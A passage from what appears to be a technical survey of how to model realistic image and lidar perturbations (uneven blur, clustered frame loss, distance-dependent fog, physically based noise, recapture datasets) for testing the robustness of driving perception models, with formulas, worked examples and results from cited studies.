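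Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*. They divided Cityscapes street scenes into square patches, perturbed each patch with probability 0.5, and measured how accurately 14 segmentation models labelled pixels inside the perturbed patches and, separately, outside them. The table gives the accuracy of three models, in per cent, under the heaviest synthetic snow.

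| Model | Clean images | Inside the snowy patches | Outside the snowy patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 11.6 | 60.4 |
| DeepLab-MobileNet | 76.7 | 25.2 | 59.9 |
| SegFormer-b1 | 80.9 | 21.1 | 74.5 |

Segmentation models use a pixel's surroundings to decide what it shows, so damage to one part of an image can cause errors in nearby clean parts. PSPNet lost 21 points on pixels that the snow did not cover, while SegFormer-b1, which uses the transformer architecture, lost only about 6. A perturbation that covers the whole image can't reveal this difference because it leaves no clean pixels.

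DeepLab-MobileNet was the most accurate of the 14 models inside the snow patches and the third least accurate outside them. An engineer who judged models only by accuracy on damaged pixels could therefore choose one that does badly on the clean parts of the same image. However, the patches were square and scattered at random. A single smear of mud shares less border with the clean area, so its effect may spread less.

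Uniform damage can also favour components that assess an image's quality as a whole. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) proposes a detector that weights its internal parts according to a single description of the whole image. When half of the thermal image was missing, the detector kept 94.2% of its clean performance, compared with 91.8% for a version that weighted the parts equally. The advantage was smaller when the damage was local than when it affected the whole image.

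Blur from forward motion is uneven for geometric reasons. A camera that moves forward by Δ metres while its shutter is open smears a stationary point by roughly

streak length ≈ x · Δ / Z

where x is the point's distance in pixels from the spot the camera is heading towards, and Z is its distance ahead in metres. At 20 m/s with a 10-millisecond exposure, Δ is 0.2 m. A sign 5 m ahead and 600 pixels from that spot leaves a 24-pixel streak, while a pedestrian 50 m ahead and 60 pixels from it smears by a quarter of a pixel. Blurring the whole image by the average, 12 pixels, would nearly erase the pedestrian, whose body might be only 10 pixels wide, and leave the sign too sharp. In this case the even perturbation makes the detector look worse at long range than it is. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a set of tests for software that tracks a camera's position, calculates motion blur from speed,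 exposure time and scene geometry, on the assumption that the camera moves straight ahead through a stationary scene.

### Over time

A car camera that records 30 frames a second produces 1,800 in a minute, so a 1% loss rate means 18 lost frames. If the losses are scattered, the car usually goes an extra thirtieth of a second without a new image, in which it travels 0.67 m at 20 m/s. If all 18 are consecutive, the loss rate is still 1%, but the gap lasts 0.6 s and the car travels 12 m.

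Real sensors can produce much longer gaps. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) measured how often a windshield-mounted tracker lost sight of the driver's head in 10.5 hours of ordinary driving with ten drivers. The 2,047 losses took up 8.5% of the time, so the average loss lasted about 1.6 s, or 47 frames. Dropping 8.5% of the frames independently in software would match the loss rate but leave out almost every gap that matters, because it would produce about 88,000 gaps averaging 1.1 frames, and a gap of half a second would practically never occur.

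Radio links to remotely driven cars may also lose data in clusters. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) lists handovers between base stations as a cause of packet loss, and *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found intermittent coverage gaps on both links it tested.

A simple way to generate clustered losses is a process that switches between a working and a failed state. If it fails with probability a per frame and recovers with probability b, then

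share of frames lost = a / (a + b)

average gap = 1 / b frames

If 1% of frames are lost in gaps that average one second at 30 frames a second, b is 1/30, a is about 0.00034, and a gap begins roughly every 100 seconds. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) tests bursts with this average length and the same overall loss rate as independent dropout, so any difference in error between the two tests comes from the clustering.

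Gap length can matter because software often has time limits. The tracker in a driving system studied in *ADPerf* (2025) treats an obstacle as gone after more than one second without a detection. When the obstacle reappeared after a series of dropped frames, the tracker gave it a new identity with no past positions. The system then predicted its path badly, replanned repeatedly and froze. Scattered losses would be very unlikely to produce a gap that long, but about 36% of gaps in the two-state process above would exceed the limit.

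Some components also keep performing worse after the sensor has recovered. *ReSMap* (2026) compares two versions of a model that builds a road map from a car's cameras and satellite images. The multi-frame version, which combines the current frame with earlier ones, did better on clean input, but the single-frame version did better under severe camera dropout. Bad frames had entered the multi-frame version's memory and continued to affect its output. On two internal measures, its percentage drop from clean input was two to three times that of the single-frame version.

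The image that replaces a missing frame also matters a lot. In one robot task in *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), blank images in two of every seven queries to the control network cut its success rate from 100% to 51%. Freezing the camera for the whole burst lowered it by at most 8 percentage points. A test called "frame drop" could use either, so its description should state which.

The harm may also depend on which camera fails. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) cut off a robot's cameras after its gripper had closed on an object. Under one control network, the robot dropped the object in 64 of 150 trials (42.7%) when the wrist camera went dark, but in only 1 of 150 when the camera covering the whole scene did. The average drop rate across the two faults is 21.7%, which is far from the rate for either one.

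Raindrops and dirt persist in a different way, because they hide the same part of every frame until they move. Suppose drops cover 10% of the image. If software places them at random in each frame, the chance that they hide a given spot for ten frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the drops stay still, the chance is 10%. A component with memory can fill in a briefly hidden spot from earlier frames, so it can handle the redrawn drops much more easily.

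*Instant Video Models* (2025) adds modules to an image network to steady its output across video frames. When patches were missing from the images, the modules raised mean intersection over union from 0.060 to 0.405. An engineer shouldn't expect the same gain when dirt hides the same patch for an entire drive.

### Between near and distant objects

Fog removes a larger share of lidar points at longer distances, because a pulse that travels further is more likely to scatter. Suppose the share of points that survives at distance d metres is exp(−0.01d). Then 90% survive at 10 m, 61% at 50 m and 37% at 100 m. If the scan's points are split equally among these three distances, 63% survive overall. Uniform random dropout with the same overall survival rate would keep about 63% at every distance.

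The effect on detection is larger than you would expect from these percentages, because distant objects already have few points. The number of points on an object is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its distance. The table uses a hypothetical pedestrian who returns 500 points at 10 m, and assumes that a detector needs at least three points to detect a pedestrian.

| Distance | Points in clear air | Average left in fog | Average left after even dropout | Chance of at least three in fog | Chance of at least three after even dropout |
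|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 500 | 452 | 313 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 50 m | 20 | 12.1 | 12.5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 100 m | 5 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 26% | 73% |

Even dropout removes too few points from the distant pedestrian and too many from the near one, who has more than enough for detection. A test based on it would give a 73% chance of detection at 100 m, when the chance in fog is 26%. The error is larger in most scans because they contain more near points than distant ones. If 80% of the points are at 10 m, 15% at 50 m and 5% at 100 m, even dropout matched to fog's total loss would keep 83% of points at every distance, more than twice the share that remains at 100 m in fog.

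Lambertenghi and colleagues used the same exponential rule in the quick lidar fog model, which stopped their car at every severity. The car coped with even thinning that removed slightly more detections. Distance may not fully explain this difference, because the fog model also adds false points close to the car. Another even thinning method left 97% of detections intact and still led to collisions at its two higher severities.

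They also applied uniform random noise only to points on vehicles and other moving objects. The system kept 97% of its detections offline, but the car collided at all three severities. When the same kind of noise covered the whole point cloud, the system kept 94% of its detections, and the car failed only at the highest severity. This is only weak evidence that concentrated noise is worse, because the severity scales may not be equivalent and each result is from a single drive.

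Data loss that is spread evenly can still harm the detection of some objects more than others. *LR-V2X* (2026) studies vehicles that share sensor information by radio, and randomly removes 90% of the packets in their messages. On one real dataset, its model's average precision (a detection score from 0 to 100) changed as follows.

| Range | No sharing | Sharing, no loss | Sharing, 90% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
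| Short | 77.2 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| Middle | 72.5 | 78.4 | 70.0 |
| Long | 51.1 | 66.0 | 49.9 |

Packet loss lowered the score by 5 points at short range and 16 at long range. At middle and long range, a vehicle that lost 90% of packets scored slightly lower than one that received no messages, although its average over the whole dataset was still higher. On a second dataset, the score for pedestrians fell by 30% of its original value, compared with 14% for vehicles and 8% for trucks. Reporting scores by distance and object type reveals such differences even when the perturbation itself is uniform.

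Noise also degrades dark objects more than bright ones. A person in a black coat at dusk reflects little light to the camera, so the noise is larger relative to the signal there than on a white van beside them. Adding the same noise to a bright daytime image doesn't reproduce this effect.

### In combination

Degradations often occur together because they have a common cause. At night, a camera keeps its shutter open for longer, which increases motion blur, and amplifies the weak signal, which makes noise more visible. Headlights add glare. Suppose night makes up 10% of driving and always brings all three effects. A perturbation model that applies each effect independently with a 10% chance would combine all three in only 0.1% of images, instead of 10%.

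Tests of one perturbation at a time can miss the harm done by such combinations. For two perturbations A and B, the interaction is the error left over after adding their separate effects:

I = e(A and B) − e(A) − e(B) + e(clean)

Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in clean images, 15% with noise and 15% with blur. If the effects added up, it would miss 25% with both. If it misses 60% instead, the interaction between noise and blur accounts for the other 35 percentage points. This could happen if the detector can use sharp outlines in a noisy image or smooth patches of colour in a blurred one, but has neither when an image is both noisy and blurred.

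The number of combinations grows quickly. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) combined four perturbations at six levels each, including zero, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. Testing the clean images and each perturbation alone covers 21 of these. For images, they used speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation on 10,000 small photographs, and they ran similar tests on text and code.

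They looked for settings that greatly reduce accuracy while keeping the input similar to the original. A setting qualified if no other did at least as well on both counts and better on one. The qualifying settings used between one and four perturbations, so a search limited to single perturbations would have missed some of them. Their search method found the full set after trying between 36% and 89% of all combinations, depending on the data and the measure of similarity. That is a useful saving, but the search would still take a lot of computation with a large detector.

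A combination of perturbations can be unrealistic even if the result looks similar to the original image. For example, a faint mixture of speckle noise and pixelation may preserve the image well but never occur in the camera under test. Dense fog makes an image look very different from its clear original, yet it may be common on a particular road.

The order in which software applies perturbations also matters. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours reduces independent noise to a third of its strength, so blurring after adding noise turns a noise level of 12 into 4. In a camera, motion blur forms before the sensor adds its noise, which stays at 12. A program that adds noise before blur would produce a much less noisy night image than the camera does.

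Existing tools test only some combinations of degradations. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* pairs rain with dirt on the lens at four levels, from 3 mm of rain an hour with 15 specks to 200 mm with 150. Because both increase together, the paired tests alone can't show the effect of heavy rain when the lens is nearly clean. Aher combines at most two degradations and never pairs extreme glare with severe low light, reasoning that some pairings are implausible. This excludes oncoming headlights on an unlit road, an important case for night driving.

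### When an even perturbation is adequate

Some real degradation is even, such as the smoothing by a camera's own processing that Becker and colleagues mention. An even blur of the right strength is a reasonable model of that smoothing. A fault that gives every image the same colour cast is also even.

How lost frames are spread over time doesn't matter if a component treats every frame separately, the losses are unrelated to what the frames show, and the engineer needs only the average error per frame. Eighteen scattered blank frames then give the same expected average error as eighteen consecutive ones. The spread does matter once a tracker or a steering system uses the component's output.

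Applying a single perturbation evenly also helps find the cause of a failure. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies one perturbation at a time to images that accompany multiple-choice questions, because mixtures would make it harder to tell which visual factor changed an answer. An engineer who finds a failure in a realistic mixture can likewise isolate the cause by removing one perturbation at a time.

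An even perturbation can sometimes be a cautious test. In the lidar example, keeping only 37% of points at every distance matches the real loss for the distant pedestrian and exceeds it for the others. A detector that passes should also work under the uneven loss, provided that removing more points never improves its performance and that the contrast between sparse and dense regions doesn't cause errors.

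In other cases, the engineer can run a small test that applies the perturbation at the same average strength, once evenly and once in a plausible uneven pattern, and compare the errors by distance, object type and length of failure. If the results agree closely, the simpler perturbation is good enough for that component. *Depth Matters* (2025) reports a similar check on a small self-driving vehicle that was losing about seven frames a second because its hardware was too slow. The vehicle completed five laps, and when the team reran the recorded data with every frame included, its steering differed from a human driver's by about the same amounts as it had with frames missing.

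## How can perturbations be derived from the physics of scene and sensor?

Fog hides distant objects before near ones, and noise shows most in dark areas. Both patterns follow from known physics, so software can compute them from the distance to each object and a few camera properties. Light from a pedestrian passes through five stages before a detector receives the image.

| Stage | What happens | Degradations that enter |
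|---|---|---|
| Air | Droplets and dust scatter light | Fog, haze, rain, turbulence |
| Lens | Glass bends light onto the sensor | Defocus, blur towards the edges, distortion, dirt, glare |
| Sensor | Pixels collect light while the shutter is open | Motion blur, noise, overexposed areas |
| Image processing | The camera fills in colours, smooths noise and brightens dark areas | Blotchy noise, lost detail, colour casts |
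| Compression | The encoder discards fine detail | Blocks, smeared texture |

The order matters because each stage also alters the degradation from earlier ones. Fog, for example, mixes light before the camera applies its tone curve, which brightens dark areas. Suppose a pixel receives equal parts of light from a dark coat (10% of the maximum brightness) and from fog (80%). The mixture is 45%, and a simple tone curve that raises this value to the power 1/2.2 gives 177 on a scale of 0 to 255. Applying the curve to the coat and the fog separately and then mixing the results gives 160. Software that adds fog to an ordinary image file therefore needs to undo the tone curve first.

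The motion-blur model in *Restoring Without Forgetting* (Ashrafee and Krawczyk, 2026) adds the sensor's readout noise after the blur, as a camera does. Compression is harder to apply in the correct order, because most source images are already compressed. Synthetic fog added to such an image fades the compression artefacts along with the distant scenery, whereas a real camera would compress the foggy image and leave artefacts in the fog too.

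### Fog

The standard model of daytime fog gives the brightness of each pixel as

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = exp(−b · d)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The distance d is in metres, and b measures the fog's density.

Visibility is an easier way to state the density. For two surfaces at the same distance, subtracting one equation from the other gives I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂) · t, so fog multiplies the contrast between them by t. Visibility V is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. Setting exp(−b · V) = 0.05 gives

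b = ln 20 / V ≈ 3.0 / V

Meteorologists call it fog when visibility is below 1 km, which makes b at least 0.003 per metre. The table shows a pedestrian in dark trousers (J = 0.1) and a light jacket (J = 0.5), in fog of brightness 0.8 with 100 m visibility.

| Distance | t | Trousers | Jacket | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 m | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
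| 50 m | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich's fog for ImageNet-C, by contrast, blends a random, cloud-like fractal pattern into the picture without regard to depth. The pattern varies across the frame, but a pedestrian at 100 m loses no more contrast on average than one at 10 m. The severity levels set the pattern's strength and roughness, so they don't correspond to any visibility in metres. This may partly explain why synthetic fog predicted segmentation scores in real fog so weakly.

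The physical model also simplifies. It assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that A is the same across the picture, which is reasonable only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, which introduced a foggy version of Cityscapes, found that sunny source images made unconvincing fog because their sharp shadows remained. Of 3,475 finely labelled images, the team kept only the 550 that showed overcast scenes and for which its software had taken the value of A from actual sky.

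Perturbations need further changes for cameras that record infrared light. *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (2023) applied ImageNet-C's noise and compression unchanged to extra colour bands, but had to extend the snow and fog effects separately to the near-infrared band, where weather looks different.

### Depth and its errors

The fog equation requires a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't supply. Cityscapes contains images of each scene from two side-by-side cameras, and an object's shift between the two views gives its depth. Matching the views often fails, for instance where a surface appears in only one of them, and this leaves holes in the depth map.

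To fill the holes, *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* divides the image into about 2,000 small patches of roughly uniform colour. It fits a plane to the depths in each patch that has enough of them, and gives each remaining patch the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour. After calculating t, it smooths t but keeps the edges that appear in the photograph.

Stereo cameras measure depth z perpendicular to the image plane, whereas fog acts along the path the light travels. For an object at an angle θ from the camera's axis, the length of that path is d = z / cos θ. At 45 degrees, a depth of 50 m means a path of 71 m, so t in the fog above is 0.12 rather than 0.22. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) points out that datasets commonly provide z, but the equation needs d.

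A small depth error Δd changes t by about b · t · Δd. Stereo errors grow roughly with the square of the distance, but t shrinks with distance, which offsets much of that growth. If a stereo pair is wrong by 5 m at 50 m and by 20 m at 100 m, t changes by about 0.03 in both cases. Holes and misplaced edges in the depth map do more harm. If a pedestrian at 15 m receives the depth of a wall 60 m away, t drops from 0.64 to 0.17, and the software nearly erases a person who would be easy to see in real fog.

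Better depth modestly improved segmentation of real foggy images. The Foggy Cityscapes team trained a segmentation model further on 498 synthetic foggy images and tested it on its 101 real ones. Mean intersection over union was 34.9% before this training. It rose to 36.2% when holes in the depth map were filled with the nearest valid depth, and to 37.8% with the full method. Under a different learning-rate schedule, the same two versions reached only 32.9% and 34.4%. Better depth added about 1.5 points under both schedules, but training on synthetic fog improved on the original model only under the first.

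Later work improved the fog at the edges of objects. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) used the hand-drawn object outlines in Cityscapes so that fog changes abruptly between a near car and a distant one behind it. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* avoided the problem by adding fog to computer-generated streets, whose exact depth is known. The paper describes its fog as far more realistic than that of Foggy Cityscapes, but the streets themselves are artificial.

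A neural network can estimate depth from a single photograph. Kar, Yeo and colleagues tested such estimates in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, using 1,280 perturbed indoor images with known depth. They measured the errors of a network that predicts surface orientation, once with fog computed from estimated depth and once with fog computed from true depth. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.78. Indoor scenes are a mild test because few surfaces are more than several metres away. The depth estimator, MiDaS, also returns only relative depth, so an engineer who wants fog with 100 m visibility must get the scale in metres from another source, such as a lidar scan of the same scene.

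### Sensor noise

Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average collects a slightly different number each time. The variance of this count equals N. Reading the charge adds a further random error with standard deviation r, the read noise, which doesn't depend on brightness. Together they give

variance = N + r²

The table uses a read noise of 5 electrons and a sensor that holds 10,000 electrons at full brightness. The last column gives the approximate noise on a scale of 0 to 255, after applying the same tone curve as before.

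| Signal (electrons) | Noise (electrons) | Noise relative to signal | Noise in the finished image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1.2 levels |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3% | 1.3 levels |
| 100 | 11 | 11% | 1.6 levels |
| 10 | 6 | 59% | 3.0 levels |

Bright pixels have more noise in electrons, but dark pixels have more in the finished image, because the tone curve stretches dark values. By day, the noise is small in both. At night, a camera might receive a hundredth of the light and amplify the signal a hundredfold to compensate. A pixel on a white van that collected 10,000 electrons by day then collects 100, and one on a black coat that collected 1,000 collects 10. In the finished image, the noise is about 13 levels on the van and 24 on the coat. Adding uniform noise of 18 levels to the finished image would therefore make the van too noisy and the coat too clean.

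Noise added after processing also has the wrong texture. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. A random error at one pixel therefore spreads to several, forming small coloured blotches. Noise reduction then removes the finest grain more easily than the blotches. Noise drawn independently for each finished pixel has no such structure, and a network may average it away more easily.

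To simulate a dark scene from a bright image, software can follow the camera's own order:

1. Undo the tone curve to get values proportional to light.
2. Convert them to electrons, and reduce them to the amount of light in the dark scene.
3. Replace each value with a random count from a Poisson distribution with that mean, then add Gaussian read noise.
4. Amplify the result, and apply the camera's processing and compression again.

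Ashrafee and Krawczyk's low-light model darkens the image and performs the third step, but its formula has no processing after the noise.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother compared Gaussian noise, which is equally strong across the image, with noise more like a camera's. They add the camera-like noise on a linear colour scale, where values are proportional to light, and make it stronger in dark pixels. One version of the DeepLabv3+ segmentation model scored 78.6% on clean images, 14.9% under Gaussian noise and 50.2% under the camera-like noise, with the noisy scores averaged over three severities. The two kinds of noise weren't matched in strength, so the gap doesn't show the effect of the pattern alone. The choice of noise also changed which model scored higher. DilatedNet, an older network, scored 15.6% under Gaussian noise, slightly ahead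 of DeepLabv3+, but 35.4% under the camera-like noise, about 15 points behind it. The Gaussian test would therefore mislead an engineer choosing between the two for a noisy camera.

### Lens blur and scene geometry

Lenses are usually sharpest near the centre of the picture. Kamann and Rother used Zemax, a lens-design program, to calculate blur that grows towards the edges. The same DeepLabv3+ model's score fell from 78.6% to 76.4% under this blur and to 60.4% under ordinary Gaussian blur. Here too, the two blurs differ in strength, and a realistic lens may blur less than the benchmark's settings.

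A lens model alone doesn't reproduce a photograph exactly. *Optical Aberration Correction in Postprocessing using Imaging Simulation* (2023) photographed a checkerboard and compared the result with several simulations of the same camera. The closest simulation included the sensor's response to different colours and the settings of the camera's image processing, which the Zemax simulation lacked.

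Optics also gives the amount of defocus at each distance. For a lens of focal length f and f-number n, focused at distance d₀, a point at distance d spreads into a disc on the sensor with diameter

c ≈ (f² / n) · |1/d₀ − 1/d|

If a 6 mm lens at f/2 is mistakenly focused at 2 m and the sensor's pixels are 3 micrometres wide, the blur disc is about 3 pixels wide for an object at 50 m and zero for one at 2 m. Applying the same blur to the whole image would not reproduce this difference.

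Kar and colleagues built such effects into 3D Common Corruptions, a set of 20 perturbations, most of which use the scene's geometry. For defocus, the software cuts the image into layers by depth, blurs each according to its distance from the layer in focus, and recombines them. For motion blur, it turns the image into a cloud of coloured points, moves a virtual camera through the cloud, fills the gaps that open behind near objects, and combines the views, so near objects smear more than distant ones. Fog follows the equation above.

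Some perturbations need a full 3D model of the scene, which lets the software add a lamp that casts correct shadows or move the camera until a plant hides part of a fridge. The usual way to hide an object is to cover random squares of the image, regardless of what could stand in front of the object.

Kar and colleagues' perturbations use physical geometry, but their severity levels aren't based on physical quantities. Where a perturbation has a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they set its five levels so that the perturbed images are, on average, as similar to their originals as the ImageNet-C images are, by a standard similarity measure. This makes the two benchmarks comparable. For a car camera, an engineer would need to replace these levels with measured speeds, exposure times and visibilities.

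Kar and colleagues also checked their defocus against 200 images from Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual-effects program. Their surface-orientation network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation was lower when they used ImageNet-C's flat defocus instead of their own. This shows that the quick method agrees with a slower one, but both produce blur in software rather than with a lens.

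### Specifying the camera with NRTK

The *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)* lets engineers specify perturbations as properties of the camera and its surroundings. The American software company Kitware developed it with US government funding, mainly for aerial and satellite images. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* sorts the toolkit's perturbations into those that act before, in and after the sensor. NRTK relies on pyBSM for the optics, an open-source library that models how radiation travels through the air and how a sensor records it.

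The toolkit models many kinds of blur with an optical transfer function, which gives the share of contrast that remains at each level of detail. Air, lens and vibration each have one, and multiplying these functions gives the function for the whole system. The toolkit turns the result into a blur and applies it to the image.

Vibration is the simplest case. If a camera shakes rapidly with a root-mean-square angle of s radians, a pattern of stripes with ν cycles per radian keeps the share

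M(ν) = exp(−2π² · s² · ν²)

of its contrast. Take a shake of 8 microradians, the setting in Kitware's example code, and stripes 10 cm apart. From 1 km away there are 10,000 cycles per radian, and 88% of the contrast survives. From 4 km there are 40,000, and only 13% survives. If the lens passes half the contrast at that level of detail, the two together leave about 7%.

The toolkit also requires the ground sample distance, the width of ground that each pixel covers. A shake of s radians at range R blurs the image by s · R divided by this width, in pixels. At 1 km and 3 cm per pixel, a shake of 8 microradians blurs the image by about a quarter of a pixel. NRTK's *Simulating Your First Operational Risk* labels 300 microradians as "light" jitter, which would blur the same image by 10 pixels. Although the unit is physical, users cannot tell from a label such as "light" how much a particular drone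 or vehicle shakes.

Focal length f sets how large an object appears in the image. An object of height H at range R covers f · H / (p · R) pixels, where p is the pixel pitch, the distance between neighbouring pixels on the sensor. With a 50 mm lens and a pitch of 5 micrometres, a person 1.8 m tall is 18 pixels high at 1 km. A 25 mm lens halves this to 9. Software can imitate the shorter lens by shrinking a detailed image, but it can't imitate a longer lens, which would capture detail the image lacks.

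Aperture affects both noise and blur. Halving its diameter admits a quarter of the light, so a dark area that gave 100 electrons gives 25, and its noise rises from 11% of the signal to 28%. The smaller opening also increases the depth of field and blurs the finest detail through diffraction. An engineer who added blur and noise independently would miss this connection. Quantum efficiency, the share of photons that the sensor converts to electrons, enters the same noise formula through N.

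NRTK has separate atmospheric models for haze and for turbulence, in which unstable air blurs and distorts the picture. The toolkit's perturbations are all presented as approximations, and there is limited evidence so far that they match real cameras.

### Lidar in fog and snow

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the power that returns from an object at distance R is multiplied by exp(−2bR), where b is the fog's extinction coefficient. At 50 m visibility, b is 0.06 per metre, and a car 30 m away returns only 2.7% of the power it would return in clear air. The droplets also reflect light. If their echo is stronger than the car's, the sensor reports a point in the fog and misses the car.

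Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, calculate the echoes from the solid object and from the fog for every point in a clear-weather scan, and keep the stronger one. This reproduces an uneven pattern they saw in real fog. False points appeared on the side of a road with open space beyond the guardrail, but not on the side with a hill, which returned a stronger echo than the fog.

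They trained five detectors on clear scans, on scans with this fog, and on scans with an earlier, simpler fog designed to match measurements in a 30-metre fog chamber. The table shows average precision in real dense fog, at the middle of three difficulty levels.

| Detector | Cars, clear training | Cars, simpler fog | Cars, physical fog | Pedestrians, clear training | Pedestrians, physical fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
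| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 38.4 | 43.5 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 25.4 | 29.5 |

Training on the physical fog improved car detection for all five detectors, by 2.8 points on average. Training on the simpler fog improved it by 1.9 points, so about two thirds of the benefit didn't require the more exact physics. Pedestrian detection improved for three detectors and worsened for two, including PV-RCNN, which had been the best at detecting pedestrians before the fog training.

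Snow needs a different model because flakes are large and separate. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) simulates individual flakes around the sensor, with sizes and numbers that depend on the snowfall rate. For each laser beam, the software calculates how much of the beam each flake in its path blocks. The beam widens by 3 mm per metre, so a 3 mm flake blocks about half of it at 2 m and a twentieth at 20 m. An echo also weakens with the square of the distance. The flake's echo is therefore about a thousand times stronger at 2 m than at 20 m, and most false points lie close to the car.

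The model can also simulate a wet road. A film of water reflects the laser away from the sensor like a mirror, and the software deletes road points whose echo drops below the sensor's noise level.

The physics mattered more this time. In real heavy snow, training with simulated flakes raised car detection for all seven detectors in the study, by 1.4 points on average. An earlier snow simulation, LISA, which weakens all lidar points according to their distance, lowered it by 0.5 points, and the fog simulation from 2021 lowered it by 0.3. Adding wet ground to the snow simulation didn't reliably help, even though water on the road explains many lost lidar points. PV-RCNN's score rose from 39.7 to 41.6 with snow alone and to 41.8 with wet ground as well, but the average gain across the seven detectors fell from 1.4 points to 1.2.

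These gains come from training, so they don't show that a detector would score the same in simulated and real snow. They suggest that a perturbation has to reproduce the right type of damage, because simulated fog, though physically sound, was no substitute for snow.

### Omitted effects and unknown parameters

Source images already contain noise, so adding more can overshoot the target. The variances of independent noises add, so an image whose noise has a standard deviation of 3 levels needs added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to reach 5, since 3² + 4² = 5².

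Synthetic fog has the opposite problem, too little noise. The fog equation multiplies the whole source image by t, including its noise. At 100 m distance and 100 m visibility, this removes 95% of that noise, whereas a real camera would add fresh noise to the bright fog. The pedestrian's jacket and trousers then differ by less than 3 levels, and daytime noise is about 1.2 levels. A detector might therefore pick out an outline in the synthetic image that noise would partly hide in a real one. Adding sensor noise after the fog corrects this.

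Visibility doesn't fully describe fog either, because the size of the droplets affects how much light they send back. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculated lidar echoes from droplet sizes instead of from visibility alone. This lowered simulated car detection by about 10% in strong advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface. In moderate fog the two methods gave similar results. The study compared one simulation with another, so it doesn't show which method better matches a real sensor.

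Extra realism takes more computing time, though sometimes only a little. Kar and colleagues' layered defocus takes 0.87 seconds for 128 small images, compared with 0.54 seconds for flat defocus. By contrast, detailed lidar snow models were too slow for Lambertenghi and colleagues' road tests.

The most persistent difficulty is that manufacturers keep many of the necessary numbers secret. The Velodyne lidar in the fog study adjusts its sensitivity by an undisclosed rule, so Hahner and colleagues rescaled the simulated intensities to fill the sensor's range. They adjusted the reflectivity of objects by trial and error until the intensities resembled those in real foggy scans. The length of the laser pulse is also uncertain. Their fog model assumes 20 nanoseconds and their snow model 10, although both simulate the lidar that recorded the same dataset. An engineer with access to the sensor can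 measure the pulse instead.

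## How can perturbations be measured or learned from real data?

Engineers who can't get a sensor's specifications can still measure its perturbations by recording its output. In controlled recapture, they photograph the same still scene while changing the camera's settings, which requires access to the camera. Other methods learn the perturbation from existing images. Some use pairs that show the same scene with and without the degradation. Others use unmatched clear and degraded images, which a fleet of cars collects during normal driving, but these methods can easily learn differences unrelated to the degradation.

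### Photographing images again

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built ImageNet-ES by showing 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographing each one repeatedly. "ES" stands for environment and sensor. Two ceiling lamps were either on or off. The camera took five photographs with automatic exposure, then worked through a grid of manual settings for ISO (which amplifies the signal), shutter speed and aperture. The grid had 64 combinations for the 1,000 validation pictures and 27 for the 1,000 test pictures, which gives

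1,000 × 2 × (5 + 64) + 1,000 × 2 × (5 + 27) = 202,000

photographs. Each one inherits the label of the picture on the screen. The one-second pauses between manual settings add up to about 50 hours, a small fraction of the 13,000 hours that ACDC's labels took.

A standard ResNet-50 recognised 86.3% of the original pictures, 50.2% of the photographs taken with manual settings and 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure. At the best manual setting it recognised 80.1%, so rephotographing the pictures from a screen accounts for at most about 6 points of the loss, and exposure accounts for the rest.

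The 50.2% accuracy is an average over an arbitrary grid of camera settings. The settings run from ISO 250 to 16,000, from 1/1,000 to 1/4 of a second, and from f/16 to f/5. Together they span about 17 photographic stops, a factor of 160,000 in brightness. No camera would choose both extremes for the same scene. The accuracy at each setting is more useful than the average, because an engineer can find out which settings a particular camera uses at night and check the accuracy at those settings.

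Baek and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the original versions of the validation images. In some runs they replaced half of these images with captured photographs, leaving out photographs too distorted to recognise. The table shows percentage accuracy on the matching test images.

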